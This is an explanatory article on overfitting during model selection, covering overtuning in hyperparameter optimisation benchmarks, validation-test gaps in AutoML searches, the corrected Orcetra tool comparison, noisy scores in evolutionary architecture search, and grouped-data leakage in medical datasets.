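| Collection | Data and models | Configurations per run | Overtuning |
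|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | 4 regression datasets, small neural networks | 62,208 | almost none |
| LCBench | 35 classification datasets, neural networks | 2,000 | minimal |
| PD1 | 18 deep-learning tasks | 1,300 or more | minimal |
| WDTB | 45 tables, tree-based models and neural networks | about 400 | most pronounced in classification scored by accuracy |
| TabZilla | 176 classification tables, many model types | about 29 | more with neural networks than with gradient boosting |
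| TabRepo | 175 tables, many model types | 30 or more | in over half of runs |
| Reshuffling | 10 two-class tasks, four model types | 500 | in over half of runs |

Across all the collections, about 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% of runs, relative overtuning was above 1, so the search ended with a worse model than the first configuration it tried. This happened in more than 15% of runs in the TabRepo and reshuffling collections. FCNet had by far the longest searches and almost no overtuning, so a long search alone isn't enough to cause it.

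These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which the best incumbent improved on the first configuration by less than 0.001. Schneider and colleagues excluded them because relative overtuning divides by that improvement and becomes unstable when it is close to zero. The 10% is therefore about 6% of all runs. The share of searches that did harm could be higher, because the excluded runs include every run in which no later incumbent beat the first configuration. In those runs, switching to a later incumbent could only make the model worse or leave it equally good.

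The test scores are also estimates. If the test set is small, the incumbent that scores best on it may have been lucky too, which makes overtuning look more common than it is. This has little effect in the reshuffling collection, where each test set has 5,000 examples.

### What makes overtuning more likely

The reshuffling collection is also the most useful for finding causes, because its creators systematically varied the model, metric, dataset size and scoring method. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 of its runs to separate the effects of these factors. The table below shows their coefficients converted into multipliers. The odds are the probability of overtuning divided by the probability of no overtuning.

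| Comparison | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 configurations instead of 50 | ×1.7 | ×1.2 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | ×5.0 | ×14.8 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | ×3.8 | ×8.8 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | ×3.3 | ×3.4 |
| AUC instead of accuracy | ×2.1 | ×0.8 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | ×1.2 | ×0.5 |
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | ×0.8 | ×0.9 |
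| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | ×0.5 | ×0.7 |

The odds of overtuning rise early in the search and then level off. In the fitted curve, they peak after about three quarters of the 500 configurations.

**Model family.** Elastic net, a linear model with few settings, had the least overtuning. CatBoost and XGBoost are gradient-boosting tools with many more settings. Their very large multipliers for relative overtuning may partly reflect small gains from tuning, since the measure divides by the gain. Test regret compares the final choice with the best configuration the search tried, without dividing by the gain. The neural network did worst on this measure. Its regret was 0.012 higher than elastic net's, while CatBoost's was 0.007 higher and XGBoost's was 0.004 higher.

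The ranking of model families also varies across collections. Gradient boosting was fairly robust in WDTB and TabZilla, but CatBoost was among the models most prone to overtuning in TabRepo. Neural networks did poorly in all three.

**Metric.** Log loss scores the predicted probabilities and penalises confident mistakes heavily. In this analysis, using log loss instead of accuracy slightly increased the odds of overtuning but halved the size of the effect. AUC made overtuning more frequent but somewhat smaller. In LCBench, PD1 and FCNet, Schneider and colleagues found accuracy or classification error to be more sensitive than log loss, probably because accuracy ignores how confident a prediction was, so a few borderline examples can change it noticeably.

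Increasing the dataset from 500 to 5,000 examples halved the odds of overtuning and reduced test regret by 0.010. This trend suggests that overtuning would be more common with 100 examples, but the experiment didn't include datasets that small. Repeated cross-validation also led to less overtuning than a single holdout.

### Do more iterations widen the gap?

Two studies of AutoML searches reached different conclusions about search length, although both measured meta-overfitting and not overtuning.

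In 2019 Fabris and Freitas, in *Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool*, ran auto-sklearn for 30 hours on each of 17 datasets, using AUC as the metric. The validation score was 0.026 higher than the test score on average, but the gap varied widely:

| Dataset | Training examples | Input columns | Validation AUC | Test AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| secom | 1,097 | 590 | 0.877 | 0.702 | 0.174 |
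| dorothea | 805 | 100,000 | 0.966 | 0.878 | 0.088 |
| german credit | 700 | 20 | 0.840 | 0.765 | 0.075 |
| dexter | 420 | 20,000 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.012 |

On dorothea, the validation score rose during the search, but the test score ended lower than it was after the first iteration. The dexter dataset is smaller than the other three in the table but had a small gap, probably because its classes are easy to tell apart. Across all 17 datasets, validation and test scores correlated at 0.90, so the validation score was still a good guide to which datasets were easy.

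The long searches often achieved little. On 11 of the 17 datasets, the final test score was within 0.01 of the score after one iteration, though five of these datasets were so easy that there was almost nothing to gain.

Fabris and Freitas expected a larger gap on datasets where the search had run for more iterations. They found a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

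Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn found an effect of search length in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). They used 48 classification and 16 regression datasets, and ran each search 100 times with 250 iterations per run. When a Bayesian search scored models on a holdout, the selected model's validation accuracy was too high by an average of 3.3 points on two-class datasets and 2.9 points on datasets with more classes.

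They distinguish two sources of this gap. Selection-based overfitting comes from picking the configuration with the best score when that score is partly luck, as in the example of 50 equal configurations, and it affects every kind of search. Adaptive overfitting occurs only when a search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. For example, if a group of similar configurations has scored well by luck, a Bayesian search will try more like them.

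To isolate adaptive overfitting, Schröder and colleagues averaged the gap over all the configurations the search proposed at a given iteration, including those it didn't keep. Luck in picking the winner doesn't affect this average. If the average grows during the search, the search must be moving towards configurations that suit the particular validation examples. The researchers found evidence of this in 41 of the 48 classification datasets, but little in regression.

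The study by Schröder and colleagues is better suited to the question because they followed the same datasets from iteration to iteration and averaged over 100 searches. Fabris and Freitas ran one search per dataset and compared different datasets. In the same 30 hours, the searches completed between 8 and 428 iterations depending on the dataset, and 17 runs are too few to separate the effect of the number of iterations from that of the dataset. Auto-sklearn also returns a weighted combination of several pipelines, which tends to reduce the gap.

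The gap between validation and test accuracy can grow without the model getting worse. Schröder and colleagues examined a census dataset called adult in detail, and found that the selected configuration's test accuracy levelled off while its validation accuracy continued to rise. The extra iterations wasted computing time and made the validation score more misleading, but on average they didn't make the model worse.

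### The Orcetra case

Selection by luck can also distort comparisons between AutoML tools. Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe in *Winning by Peeking* how this happened with their own tool, Orcetra, a fairly simple random search over standard models. They compared it with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 OpenML datasets with a 60-second time limit. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest.

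The comparison was unfair in two ways. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score, while the other tools selected models using training data and used the test data once. Orcetra also checked the elapsed time only between candidates, so it never interrupted one that was still training. It took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

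Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on a random sample of 143 datasets. This time Orcetra chose its model on validation data, an outside process enforced the time limit, and each tool had an equal share of the computer.

| Share of the 143 datasets won | Original comparison | Corrected comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| AutoGluon | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| FLAML | 11.2% | 28.0% |
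| Ties | 9.8% | 10.5% |

Orcetra still won slightly more often than either rival, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. If the tools had been equally good, the probability of a result as one-sided as the original one would have been below 10⁻²⁰ against either rival. But this kind of significance test can't detect a bias that favours the same tool on dataset after dataset.

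To separate the two faults, Zhang and Zhao recorded both validation and test scores during the corrected searches. With the same candidates and training data, Orcetra would have won on 37.5% of the 104 datasets if it had chosen models by test score and 32.7% if it had chosen them by validation score, a difference of 4.8 percentage points, or five datasets. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time.

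That attribution is less certain, because they reached it mainly by elimination. In an earlier comparison with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML had nearly equal median times, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of datasets. Either choosing on test data mattered more in that comparison, or FLAML does poorly with so little time.

Zhang and Zhao also checked a simple formula for how much the best of K scores can exceed the true accuracy:

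$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

Here σ is the standard error of one model's test score. With K = 40 candidates, the formula gave an average of 1.30 percentage points across the classification datasets. The measured bias was much smaller. It averaged 0.11 points after two candidates and 0.27 points after 80, about a fifth of the bound. There are several reasons for the difference:

- All candidates used the same test rows, so much of the noise was common to all of them and couldn't help one beat another. Zhang and Zhao consider this the main reason.
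- The formula measures how far the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's true accuracy. The measured bias compares the winner with the candidate that validation data would have chosen, which is usually better than average.
- The formula overstates the expected maximum even for independent scores. For 50 candidates it gives 2.80 standard errors, while the exact figure is 2.25.
- The corrected searches tried a median of only 16 candidates.

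When tools score almost equally, even a small bias can change which one wins on many datasets. Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on the classification datasets was only 0.10 points. Zhang and Zhao found that choosing on test data made no difference to the score on two thirds of the classification datasets where they measured the bias, but added 3.25 points on one dataset.

The median classification dataset in the original comparison had 6,000 test rows. With 20 test rows, as in the example of 100 patients, the standard error would be about 17 times larger. If the bias grew in proportion, it would rise from 0.27 points to nearly 5.

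## What does a noisy score do to evolutionary architecture search?

In an evolutionary search, a network's score determines whether it survives and whether the search builds new networks from it. A network that scores well by chance can therefore become the parent of many others and pull the search towards a mediocre design.

### One generation, step by step

Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, used a simple version of the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their search kept a population of 1,000 networks and repeated four steps:

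1. Pick two networks at random and compare their scores.
2. Delete the one with the lower score.
3. Copy the other one and change the copy at random, for example by adding a layer or removing a connection.
4. Train the copy, score it once on the validation images, and add it to the population.

Evaluation noise enters at step 4, and the search reuses the noisy score every time it picks the network at step 1. A network whose score is too high by chance wins most of its comparisons, is copied many times, and is removed only when it is compared with a higher-scoring network. A good network whose score is too low by chance may lose its first comparison, and the search cannot correct the mistake.

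Real and colleagues had 5,000 validation images, so an accuracy estimate of 94% had a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With 20 images, the standard error would be 5.3 points.

The effect of a noisy score is easiest to see when there is only one parent. In *A Genetic Programming Approach to Designing Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), Suganuma, Shirakawa and Nagao made two changed copies of the parent in each generation, trained both, and kept the best of the three. The parent kept its original score in these comparisons. Each score was the highest validation accuracy from the last ten passes over the training data, which favors lucky results a little more.

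Suppose the noise in scores has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a parent with a true accuracy of 76% scored 80%. About one network in 44 scores that far above its true accuracy. A child with a true accuracy of 77% has about a 7% chance of scoring above 80% and replacing this parent. On average, the search would need 15 such children to replace the parent, even though each is better than the parent. If the software scored the parent again before each comparison, each child's chance of replacing it would be 64%.

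### Averaging, re-scoring and larger populations

The most direct remedy is to train each candidate several times with different seeds and splits and average the scores. With n independent trainings, the standard error falls by a factor of √n, but the same amount of computation covers only 1/n as many candidates. Eve and colleagues found that new splits are usually a better use of the extra trainings than new seeds on one split.

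Re-scoring only the survivors takes less computation. In the one-parent search, it would mean three trainings per generation instead of two. Averaging the parent's old and new scores is safer than replacing the old one, because a single unlucky score could otherwise remove a good parent.

A larger population can also help. In the 2017 experiments by Real and colleagues, larger populations produced more accurate networks. The researchers attribute this to avoiding local optima, designs that no single change can improve, rather than to coping with noise. But a large population probably also holds several relatives of any good design, so one unlucky score is less likely to eliminate it. The drawback is again the extra computation. If a search can evaluate only 200 candidates, a starting population of 100 uses up half of those evaluations before evolution begins.

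### Retiring old networks

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) changed the rule for deleting networks. The search kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, made a changed copy of the best-scoring one, and deleted the oldest network in the population, however high its score. A design could then last only through its descendants, and the search trained and scored each of those from scratch. About one copy in 20 was unchanged, so scoring it tested the same design again.

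This rule limits the damage from a lucky score but doesn't prevent it. The top-scoring network has a 22% chance of being in any sample of 25, so it can have about 22 children before the search removes it. If the search deleted the worst network in each sample instead, the same network could stay for the whole run of 20,000 networks. It could have more than 4,000 children if nothing outscored it.

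In small-scale tests, retirement led to significantly higher accuracy in four of five combinations of dataset and search space. The exception was a set of very short runs. The tests don't show why retirement helps. Real and colleagues suggest that it protects the search from noise, but they describe this explanation as speculation.

They tested this explanation on an artificial problem in which noise was the only difficulty. Each candidate was a string of zeros and ones, its true score was the share of zeros, and each measurement added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Changing one digit moves the true score by 0.1 in a string of 10, ten times the noise, but by only 0.01 in a string of 100, the same as the noise. Retirement made little difference for short strings and helped more as the strings grew longer, which fits the explanation.

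The search still returns the highest-scoring network in its whole history, which may have scored well by luck, so the top networks need to be scored again. In the main experiments, the researchers enlarged and retrained the best 20 networks from each search.

### Changing the split during the search

Another remedy is to change the validation data periodically, so that no candidate can benefit from the same lucky split for long. *RECIPE* (De Sa, Pinto and colleagues, 2017) presents an evolutionary tool that searches for complete pipelines, not only network designs. *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* (Alcobaça and de Carvalho, 2025) lists the tool's periodic changes of split as a protection against overfitting.

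*Geração automática de fluxos de tarefas para problemas de aprendizado de máquina* (Pinto, 2018) describes how RECIPE redraws the training and validation parts every five generations. The best score in the population goes up and down as a result, so the tool must be rescoring its survivors. Otherwise, changing the split would make the comparisons worse, because old and new candidates would have been scored on different validation examples.

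There is little evidence that the redrawing helps. Pinto compared RECIPE with a random search on ten datasets of 104 to 1,728 rows, at least six of them with fewer than 500. Both methods had about 1,500 evaluations. RECIPE was significantly better on one dataset and worse on another, with no significant difference on the other eight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the redrawing. One pipeline also quickly took over RECIPE's population, so only 13–26% of its evaluations went to distinct pipelines, compared with about 66% in the random search.

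A later version of RECIPE kept more variety. On one dataset of 846 vehicles in four classes, it did well in training but had an average F1 score of 0.245 on test data, about as good as guessing. Pinto attributes this to overfitting, but a coding error could also explain it. When class labels are text, the sample program in the thesis replaces the values in every column with code numbers, separately for the training and test data. The same measurement can then get different codes in the two sets, which would ruin the test score of even a good model.

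### Testing careful scoring on medical scans

Dushatskiy and colleagues tested directly whether more careful scoring leads to better networks when the total number of trainings stays the same. They used the 30 prostate scans described earlier and 100 heart scans, one per patient. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the software's outline R matches the expert's outline P:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|R \cap P|}{|R| + |P|}$$

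It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and the researchers averaged it over the parts of the organ.

They first showed how unreliable a single score was. They took the prostate networks from a search of 200 evaluations and trained each with two different seeds. Among the top 20% of networks, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.1, so a network's rank under one seed barely predicted its rank under the other. Two different data splits gave a similar result.

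The top networks are close in quality, so their correlation would be lower than that of the whole set in any case. There were only about 40 of them, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.4. But the low correlation still matters, because these networks compete with one another late in a search. Dushatskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, so the problem isn't limited to small datasets.

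The main experiment compared three ways of scoring a candidate:

| Scoring scheme | Trainings per candidate | Candidates with 375 trainings | Candidates with 3,000 trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split and seed | 1 | 375 | 3,000 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 75 | 600 |
| Three rounds of five-fold cross-validation | 15 | 25 | 200 |

There were also intermediate budgets of 750 and 1,500 trainings. The researchers combined each scheme with four search algorithms:

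- Local search goes through the design choices in random order and takes the best option for each.
- GOMEA is an evolutionary algorithm that tries to detect which choices work well together and passes them on as a unit.
- SAGOMEA adds a surrogate model to GOMEA, so that it can estimate some scores without training a network.
- TPE is a Bayesian search.

The researchers ran each combination five times. They tested only SAGOMEA and TPE on the heart scans and with the largest budget, because these two had reached the highest search scores. Finally, they retrained the five best networks from each run with new seeds and new splits, using three rounds of cross-validation. The independent score is the average of the resulting scores.

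### How often the better network wins

To explain the effect of noise, Dushatskiy and colleagues took two good prostate networks whose independent scores differed by about 0.01. They scored both 30 times under each scheme and counted how often the better one got the higher score.

If the difference between the two scores is normally distributed with mean δ and standard deviation s, the better network wins with probability Φ(δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging n independent trainings raises this to

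$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{s}\right)$$

The result for a single training, 17 out of 30, implies that δ/s is about 0.17. This gives predictions for the other two schemes:

| Trainings per score | Better network won | Share | Predicted from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 30 | 57% | n/a |
| 5 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 65% |
| 15 | 29 of 30 | 97% | 74% |

When each candidate was trained once, picking the better of these two networks was only slightly more reliable than chance. An evolutionary search that relies on such comparisons to choose parents from among its best networks chooses them almost at random.

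Fifteen trainings helped much more than the formula predicts. This may be partly chance, since 17 out of 30 is a rough estimate. If the true rate for one training were 64%, the formula would predict 79% and 92%, and none of the three observed counts would be surprising.

Cross-validation may also have an advantage that the formula leaves out. A single split scores the networks on only six scans, which may happen to suit the worse network. Five-fold cross-validation scores them on each of the 30 scans once, so it removes this source of luck instead of only reducing it.

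### Did careful scoring find better networks?

The table shows the average results on the prostate scans with 3,000 trainings.

| Scoring scheme | SAGOMEA, search score | SAGOMEA, independent score | TPE, search score | TPE, independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Cross-validation | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.715 |
| Three rounds | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.719 |

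With SAGOMEA and a single split, the search score was 0.058 higher than the independent score. Cross-validation reduced the gap to 0.006. The single-split gap may be partly due to the six validation scans being easier than average, which would raise every network's score without changing the ranking.

The networks improved much less. Cross-validation raised SAGOMEA's independent score by only 0.003 on the prostate scans, from 0.719 to 0.722, and by 0.002 on the heart scans, from 0.892 to 0.894. With TPE, it lowered the prostate score by 0.001 and raised the heart score by 0.001. The main benefit of cross-validation in this experiment was therefore a trustworthy score, while the improvement in the networks was small and less certain.

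Careful scoring needs a large enough budget. With 375 trainings, SAGOMEA reached 0.712 on the prostate scans using a single split, but only 0.689 using three rounds of cross-validation, which left it 25 candidates to try. Results with three rounds improved steadily as the budget grew, and Dushatskiy and colleagues expect these results might catch up if the budget exceeded 3,000 trainings. The researchers recommend one round of cross-validation as a compromise.

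Searching longer with a single split brought little benefit. Between 1,500 and 3,000 trainings, TPE's search score on the prostate scans rose from 0.767 to 0.770, while its independent score fell from 0.718 to 0.716. The fall is too small to show that the longer search did harm, but the higher search score didn't reflect a better network.

A surrogate model can smooth out noise because it estimates one network's score from the scores of many similar ones. SAGOMEA uses a surrogate mainly to save trainings, but comparing it with plain GOMEA also gives some evidence about how surrogates behave with noisy scores. With a single split and 1,500 trainings, SAGOMEA's search score was 0.035 higher than GOMEA's, while its independent score was only 0.007 higher. With cross-validation, the leads were 0.010 and 0.005. The surrogate helped in both cases, but with the noisy single-split scores, most of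 its apparent advantage disappeared on retesting.

Few of the differences between scoring schemes were statistically significant. Cross-validation was significantly better than a single split in 4 of the 24 comparisons listed, all with SAGOMEA. Three of these were on the heart scans, with budgets of 750 or more trainings. The fourth was on the prostate scans, where the paper's text gives a budget of 375 trainings but its table of p-values shows 3,000. Three rounds of cross-validation were never significantly better than a single split.

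Even these four results are probably weaker than they look. An exact rank test comparing five runs of one scheme with five of the other can't give a p-value below 0.004, yet the table lists several that round to 0.000. So the tests must have used more than one network per run, presumably all five finalists. Finalists from the same search tend to resemble each other, so they aren't five independent results.

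The independent scores came from the same scans that had guided the search, so they can't show whether a network would still outperform the others on new patients.

### Comparison with standard networks

Dushatskiy and colleagues also compared the networks they found with four standard ones. Three were versions of U-Net, a common design for outlining objects in images, and the fourth was nnU-Net, which sets up its own network by fixed rules. For each scoring scheme, they took the network with the highest search score across all runs and algorithms and reported its independent score.

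| Network | Prostate | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net with ResNet-18 | 0.690 | 0.893 |
| U-Net with EfficientNet-b0 | 0.703 | 0.885 |
| U-Net with EfficientNet-b7 | 0.707 | 0.895 |
| nnU-Net | 0.699 | 0.897 |
| Search with a single split | 0.723 | 0.894 |
| Search with cross-validation | 0.723 | 0.896 |
| Search with three rounds | 0.726 | 0.897 |

On the prostate scans, all three searches beat the best standard network by at least 0.016, which is several times the difference between the scoring schemes. Using a search therefore mattered more here than how it scored its candidates. On the heart scans, the best search only matched nnU-Net.

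The comparison somewhat favours the searched networks, because the searches had already tried thousands of designs on these scans. nnU-Net, however, had the advantage of processing the images at a higher resolution. To save time, the researchers used two-dimensional image patches, fairly small networks and short training. They expect that larger patches, three-dimensional processing and longer training could improve the results, and the ranking of the networks might change too.

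### An earlier test with 5,000 photographs

Suganuma and colleagues tried evolutionary search with limited data in 2017. They gave their one-parent search, CGP-CNN, only 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, 4,500 for training and 500 for scoring. After 1,500 generations, they retrained the winner on all 5,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. It misclassified 23.5% of them, while the hand-designed networks VGG and ResNet each misclassified 24.1%.

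The 0.6-point lead is weak evidence. With 500 validation images, each score in the search had a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the search could easily have missed better designs. The researchers ran the search once for each of two sets of building blocks. When they later repeated it with the full training data, six runs had final error rates from 5.66% to 6.81%, a range wider than the lead in the small-data test. The researchers also didn't adapt VGG and ResNet, which were designed for larger datasets, to the small one.

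Suganuma and colleagues then retrained a design from the small-data search on all 50,000 training images, which lowered its error rate to 8.05%. A search using the full data and the same building blocks had found a design with an error rate of 6.75%. The small dataset was enough to find a reasonable design, but probably not the best one for a larger dataset.

### Evolution against random search

If noise makes the choice of parents nearly random, an evolutionary search should do little better than a random one. Dushatskiy and colleagues didn't include a random search, so their experiment can't show how much evolution still helped despite the noise. Other comparisons give mixed results.

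Real and colleagues reported the largest advantage for evolution in their 2017 experiments. Five evolutionary runs averaged 94.1% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. When the researchers chose at random which networks to reproduce and which to delete, the search reached only 87.3%. Both searches had the same hardware and time, but the random one did about 1/450 as much computation per run because it produced mostly small networks. Every search also started from single-layer networks, so random changes alone were unlikely to build a good one.

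In the 2018 experiments, Real and colleagues used a search space in which every candidate already had a sensible overall structure. They ran evolution, random search and reinforcement learning five times each. In the reinforcement learning runs, a second neural network proposed designs and learned from their scores. Evolution and reinforcement learning both found more accurate networks than random search, and evolution improved fastest in the early stages.

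Nunes and Pappa (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search in Graph Neural Networks*, made the same three-way comparison for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They used seven datasets and two search spaces. Each search tried 1,000 candidates and ran five times. They concluded that the three methods were about equally accurate and that random search was usually the fastest.

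Evolution had a higher average than random search in 11 of the 14 cases, but only by one or two points. Random search was higher in one case, and they tied in two. Nunes and Pappa suggest that many of the design choices made no difference to accuracy. The first random population already contained many good networks, which left evolution little to improve. Noise could have contributed, since the validation sets had 500 nodes, but the study didn't measure its effect.

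These studies suggest that evolution is worth its extra complexity when good designs are rare and the scores can distinguish them from bad ones. On a dataset of 100 examples, the scores often can't. If the search space also contains mostly reasonable designs, random search with careful scoring of the finalists is a sensible alternative.

### Recent studies on small datasets

Studies from 2025 and 2026 add some evidence, although most address slightly different questions. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) applied evolutionary search with a surrogate model to recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs). The search trained only 50 candidate networks. It found better networks than random search did with the same number of candidates, although random search finished half an hour to two hours sooner. This suggests that evolution with a surrogate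 can help even when very few candidates are trained.

The researchers also reduced the training data used during the search to 25%, 50% or 75% while keeping the validation set fixed. Searching with half the data sometimes led to a better network than searching with all of it. They take this as support for the idea that a score that takes little compute is often good enough to rank candidates. But the scores may also have been so noisy that luck decided which search did better. Repeating the searches with new validation splits would help distinguish the two explanations.

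*Q-PhotoNAS* (2026), a search for hybrid quantum networks, examined how long candidates must train before their ranking settles. With 5,000 images from MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, the rank correlation reached 0.86 after two passes over the training data. With 1,000 images from a smaller digit collection, it was 0.76 after four passes and 0.95 after five. The researchers attribute the slower start to noisier scores on the smaller dataset. This suggests that cutting training short is riskier when data are scarce. But a ranking that settles during training can still change with another seed or split, and Dushatskiy and colleagues studied that kind of noise.

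Some newer search methods also average over several splits. *Efficient Architecture Search under Leave-One-Subject-Out Evaluation* (2026) introduces PainNAS, which searches for networks that interpret signals from the human body and scores each candidate on several folds. *Efficient Leakage-Free Neural Architecture Search under Leave-One-Subject-Out Evaluation* (2026), a short related paper, reports better results than the baseline network, using far fewer parameters. That is encouraging for search on small datasets, but a comparison with a baseline can't show how much of the gain came from the more careful scoring. PainNAS also chooses the network for each person without using any of that person's recordings, a precaution that ordinary cross-validation doesn't provide.

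## What if the examples come from different people, sites or conditions?

The calculations so far assume that each example is drawn independently from the population, which is not true when the data come in groups. If 10 patients each contribute 50 heart recordings, the table has 500 rows but only 10 patients from which to learn how patients differ.

### How much 500 recordings are worth

If each of G patients supplies m recordings, there are n = Gm recordings in total. Let σ² be the variance of a model's error on one recording, and ρ the correlation between its errors on two recordings from the same patient. Errors on different patients are independent. The variance of the average error is then

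$$\frac{G\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent examples it would be σ²/n. The recordings are therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, known as the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 50 recordings per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 500/25.5, or about 20. The table shows other cases, with the standard error for a model that is right 80% of the time.

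| Patients | Recordings per patient | Correlation | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.1 | 85 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.5 | 20 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 167 | 3.1 |

Recording the same 10 patients ten times as often barely increases the effective sample size, which can never exceed G/ρ, where G is the number of patients and ρ is the correlation between recordings from the same patient. Spreading the same 500 recordings over 100 patients makes the effective sample size eight times larger.

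The correlation is rarely known in advance, and it differs from model to model. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) count more strictly, treating 600 segments of EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) from 30 people as 30 independent units if the model is meant for new people. The formula gives the same count when ρ is 1.

A small effective sample also makes a search more misleading. In the earlier example, a search tried 50 equally good configurations whose errors had a correlation of 0.8. The winning score would be about 2 points too high with 500 independent examples, but about 9 points too high with an effective sample of 20.

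### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

A random split that holds out a fifth of the recordings puts about 40 from each patient in the training part and 10 in the scoring part. Recordings from one patient resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as body shape or electrode placement. If every patient has a single diagnosis, a model can score well by matching each recording to a patient in the training part and predicting that patient's diagnosis, which doesn't work for a new patient.

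An automated search makes the problem worse because it compares many configurations, and under a random split, those that best pick up patient-specific detail tend to get the highest validation scores. Repeating the random split doesn't help because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, it can give a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. Leaving out one recording at a time doesn't help either, since the patient's other 49 recordings stay in the training set.

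The size of the effect varies. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) compared both kinds of split on images used to detect leukaemia. Two standard models using fixed image features had AUCs of 0.920 and 0.916 with random splits, and 0.880 and 0.878 when no patient appeared in both the training and test data. According to the paper, the gap should be larger for networks trained directly on the images, but this wasn't tested.

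The drop can be larger between hospitals. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, a model for identifying respiratory infections had an average AUC of 0.770 in internal validation and 0.684 on data from hospitals not used in training. All seven hospitals were in one Chinese province and followed the same protocol, so hospitals further apart might differ more.

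For a search, it matters even more whether the split changes the ranking of the models. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 142 tables, tested this on two grouped datasets. On one, musk, almost every model had zero error under random splits. The rank correlation between the random and grouped results was 0.60 on musk and 0.49 on the other dataset, so the kind of split partly determined which model appeared best.

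Ordinary random cross-validation doesn't reveal any of these problems. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measures many kinds of leakage, meaning information that reaches the model during training or selection but wouldn't be available in real use. Choosing among models by their test scores inflated the AUC by an average of 0.040 across 2,047 tables. Comparing leaky and supposedly clean versions of a procedure this way can't detect the effect of scattering related rows across folds, because both versions scatter them. On a few datasets with a real time order, random splits inflated the AUC by an average of 0.023. Roth leaves open how large the effect is for grouped data.

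### Splitting by group, and what it costs

A grouped split puts all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set. With ten patients, leave-one-group-out trains on nine and scores on the tenth, repeating until each patient has been held out once.

Which group to split by depends on what will be new when the model is used. A model for new patients at the same hospital needs data split by patient, but one that will be used at new hospitals needs data split by hospital. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compared over 100,000 trained models, recommends splitting by person except for tasks such as brain–computer interfaces, where a model may only ever serve the person it was trained on. A random split can be fine in such cases.

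Grouped scores are usually lower, and they are noisy when there are few groups. *Efficient Architecture Search under Leave-One-Subject-Out Evaluation* used a set of pain recordings from 87 people, in which accuracy on each held-out person had a standard deviation of about 14.5 percentage points. The standard error of the average accuracy is therefore 1.6 points with 87 people, but it would be 4.6 points with 10, which is far too large to tell two good configurations apart.

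Datasets usually include even fewer hospitals. In the respiratory study, macro-F1 was 0.140 at the best held-out hospital and 0.049 at the worst. A team that held out only one hospital could have reported either figure.

Having few groups causes two further difficulties:

- **Missing classes.** If only three of 10 patients have the disease, some scoring parts will contain no cases at all. Software can try to balance the classes, but it can't divide a patient.
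- **Less varied training data.** With three hospitals, each model in a leave-one-out test learns from two, while the final model learns from all three.

Repeating the split helps somewhat. There are 45 ways to hold out two of 10 patients, and averaging over all of them gives an estimate that doesn't depend on which pair was chosen. As with ungrouped data, repeating the split can reduce the variance only to a certain level, and reducing it further requires new patients.

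### Grouping inside the search

A user can keep groups together when setting aside the test set but forget to do so in the splits inside the search. Sauer and colleagues note that the final error estimate is biased only if the final evaluation ignores the groups, but they still recommend grouping during tuning. Without it, the test score is unbiased, but the search may have chosen the configuration for its ability to recognise patients.

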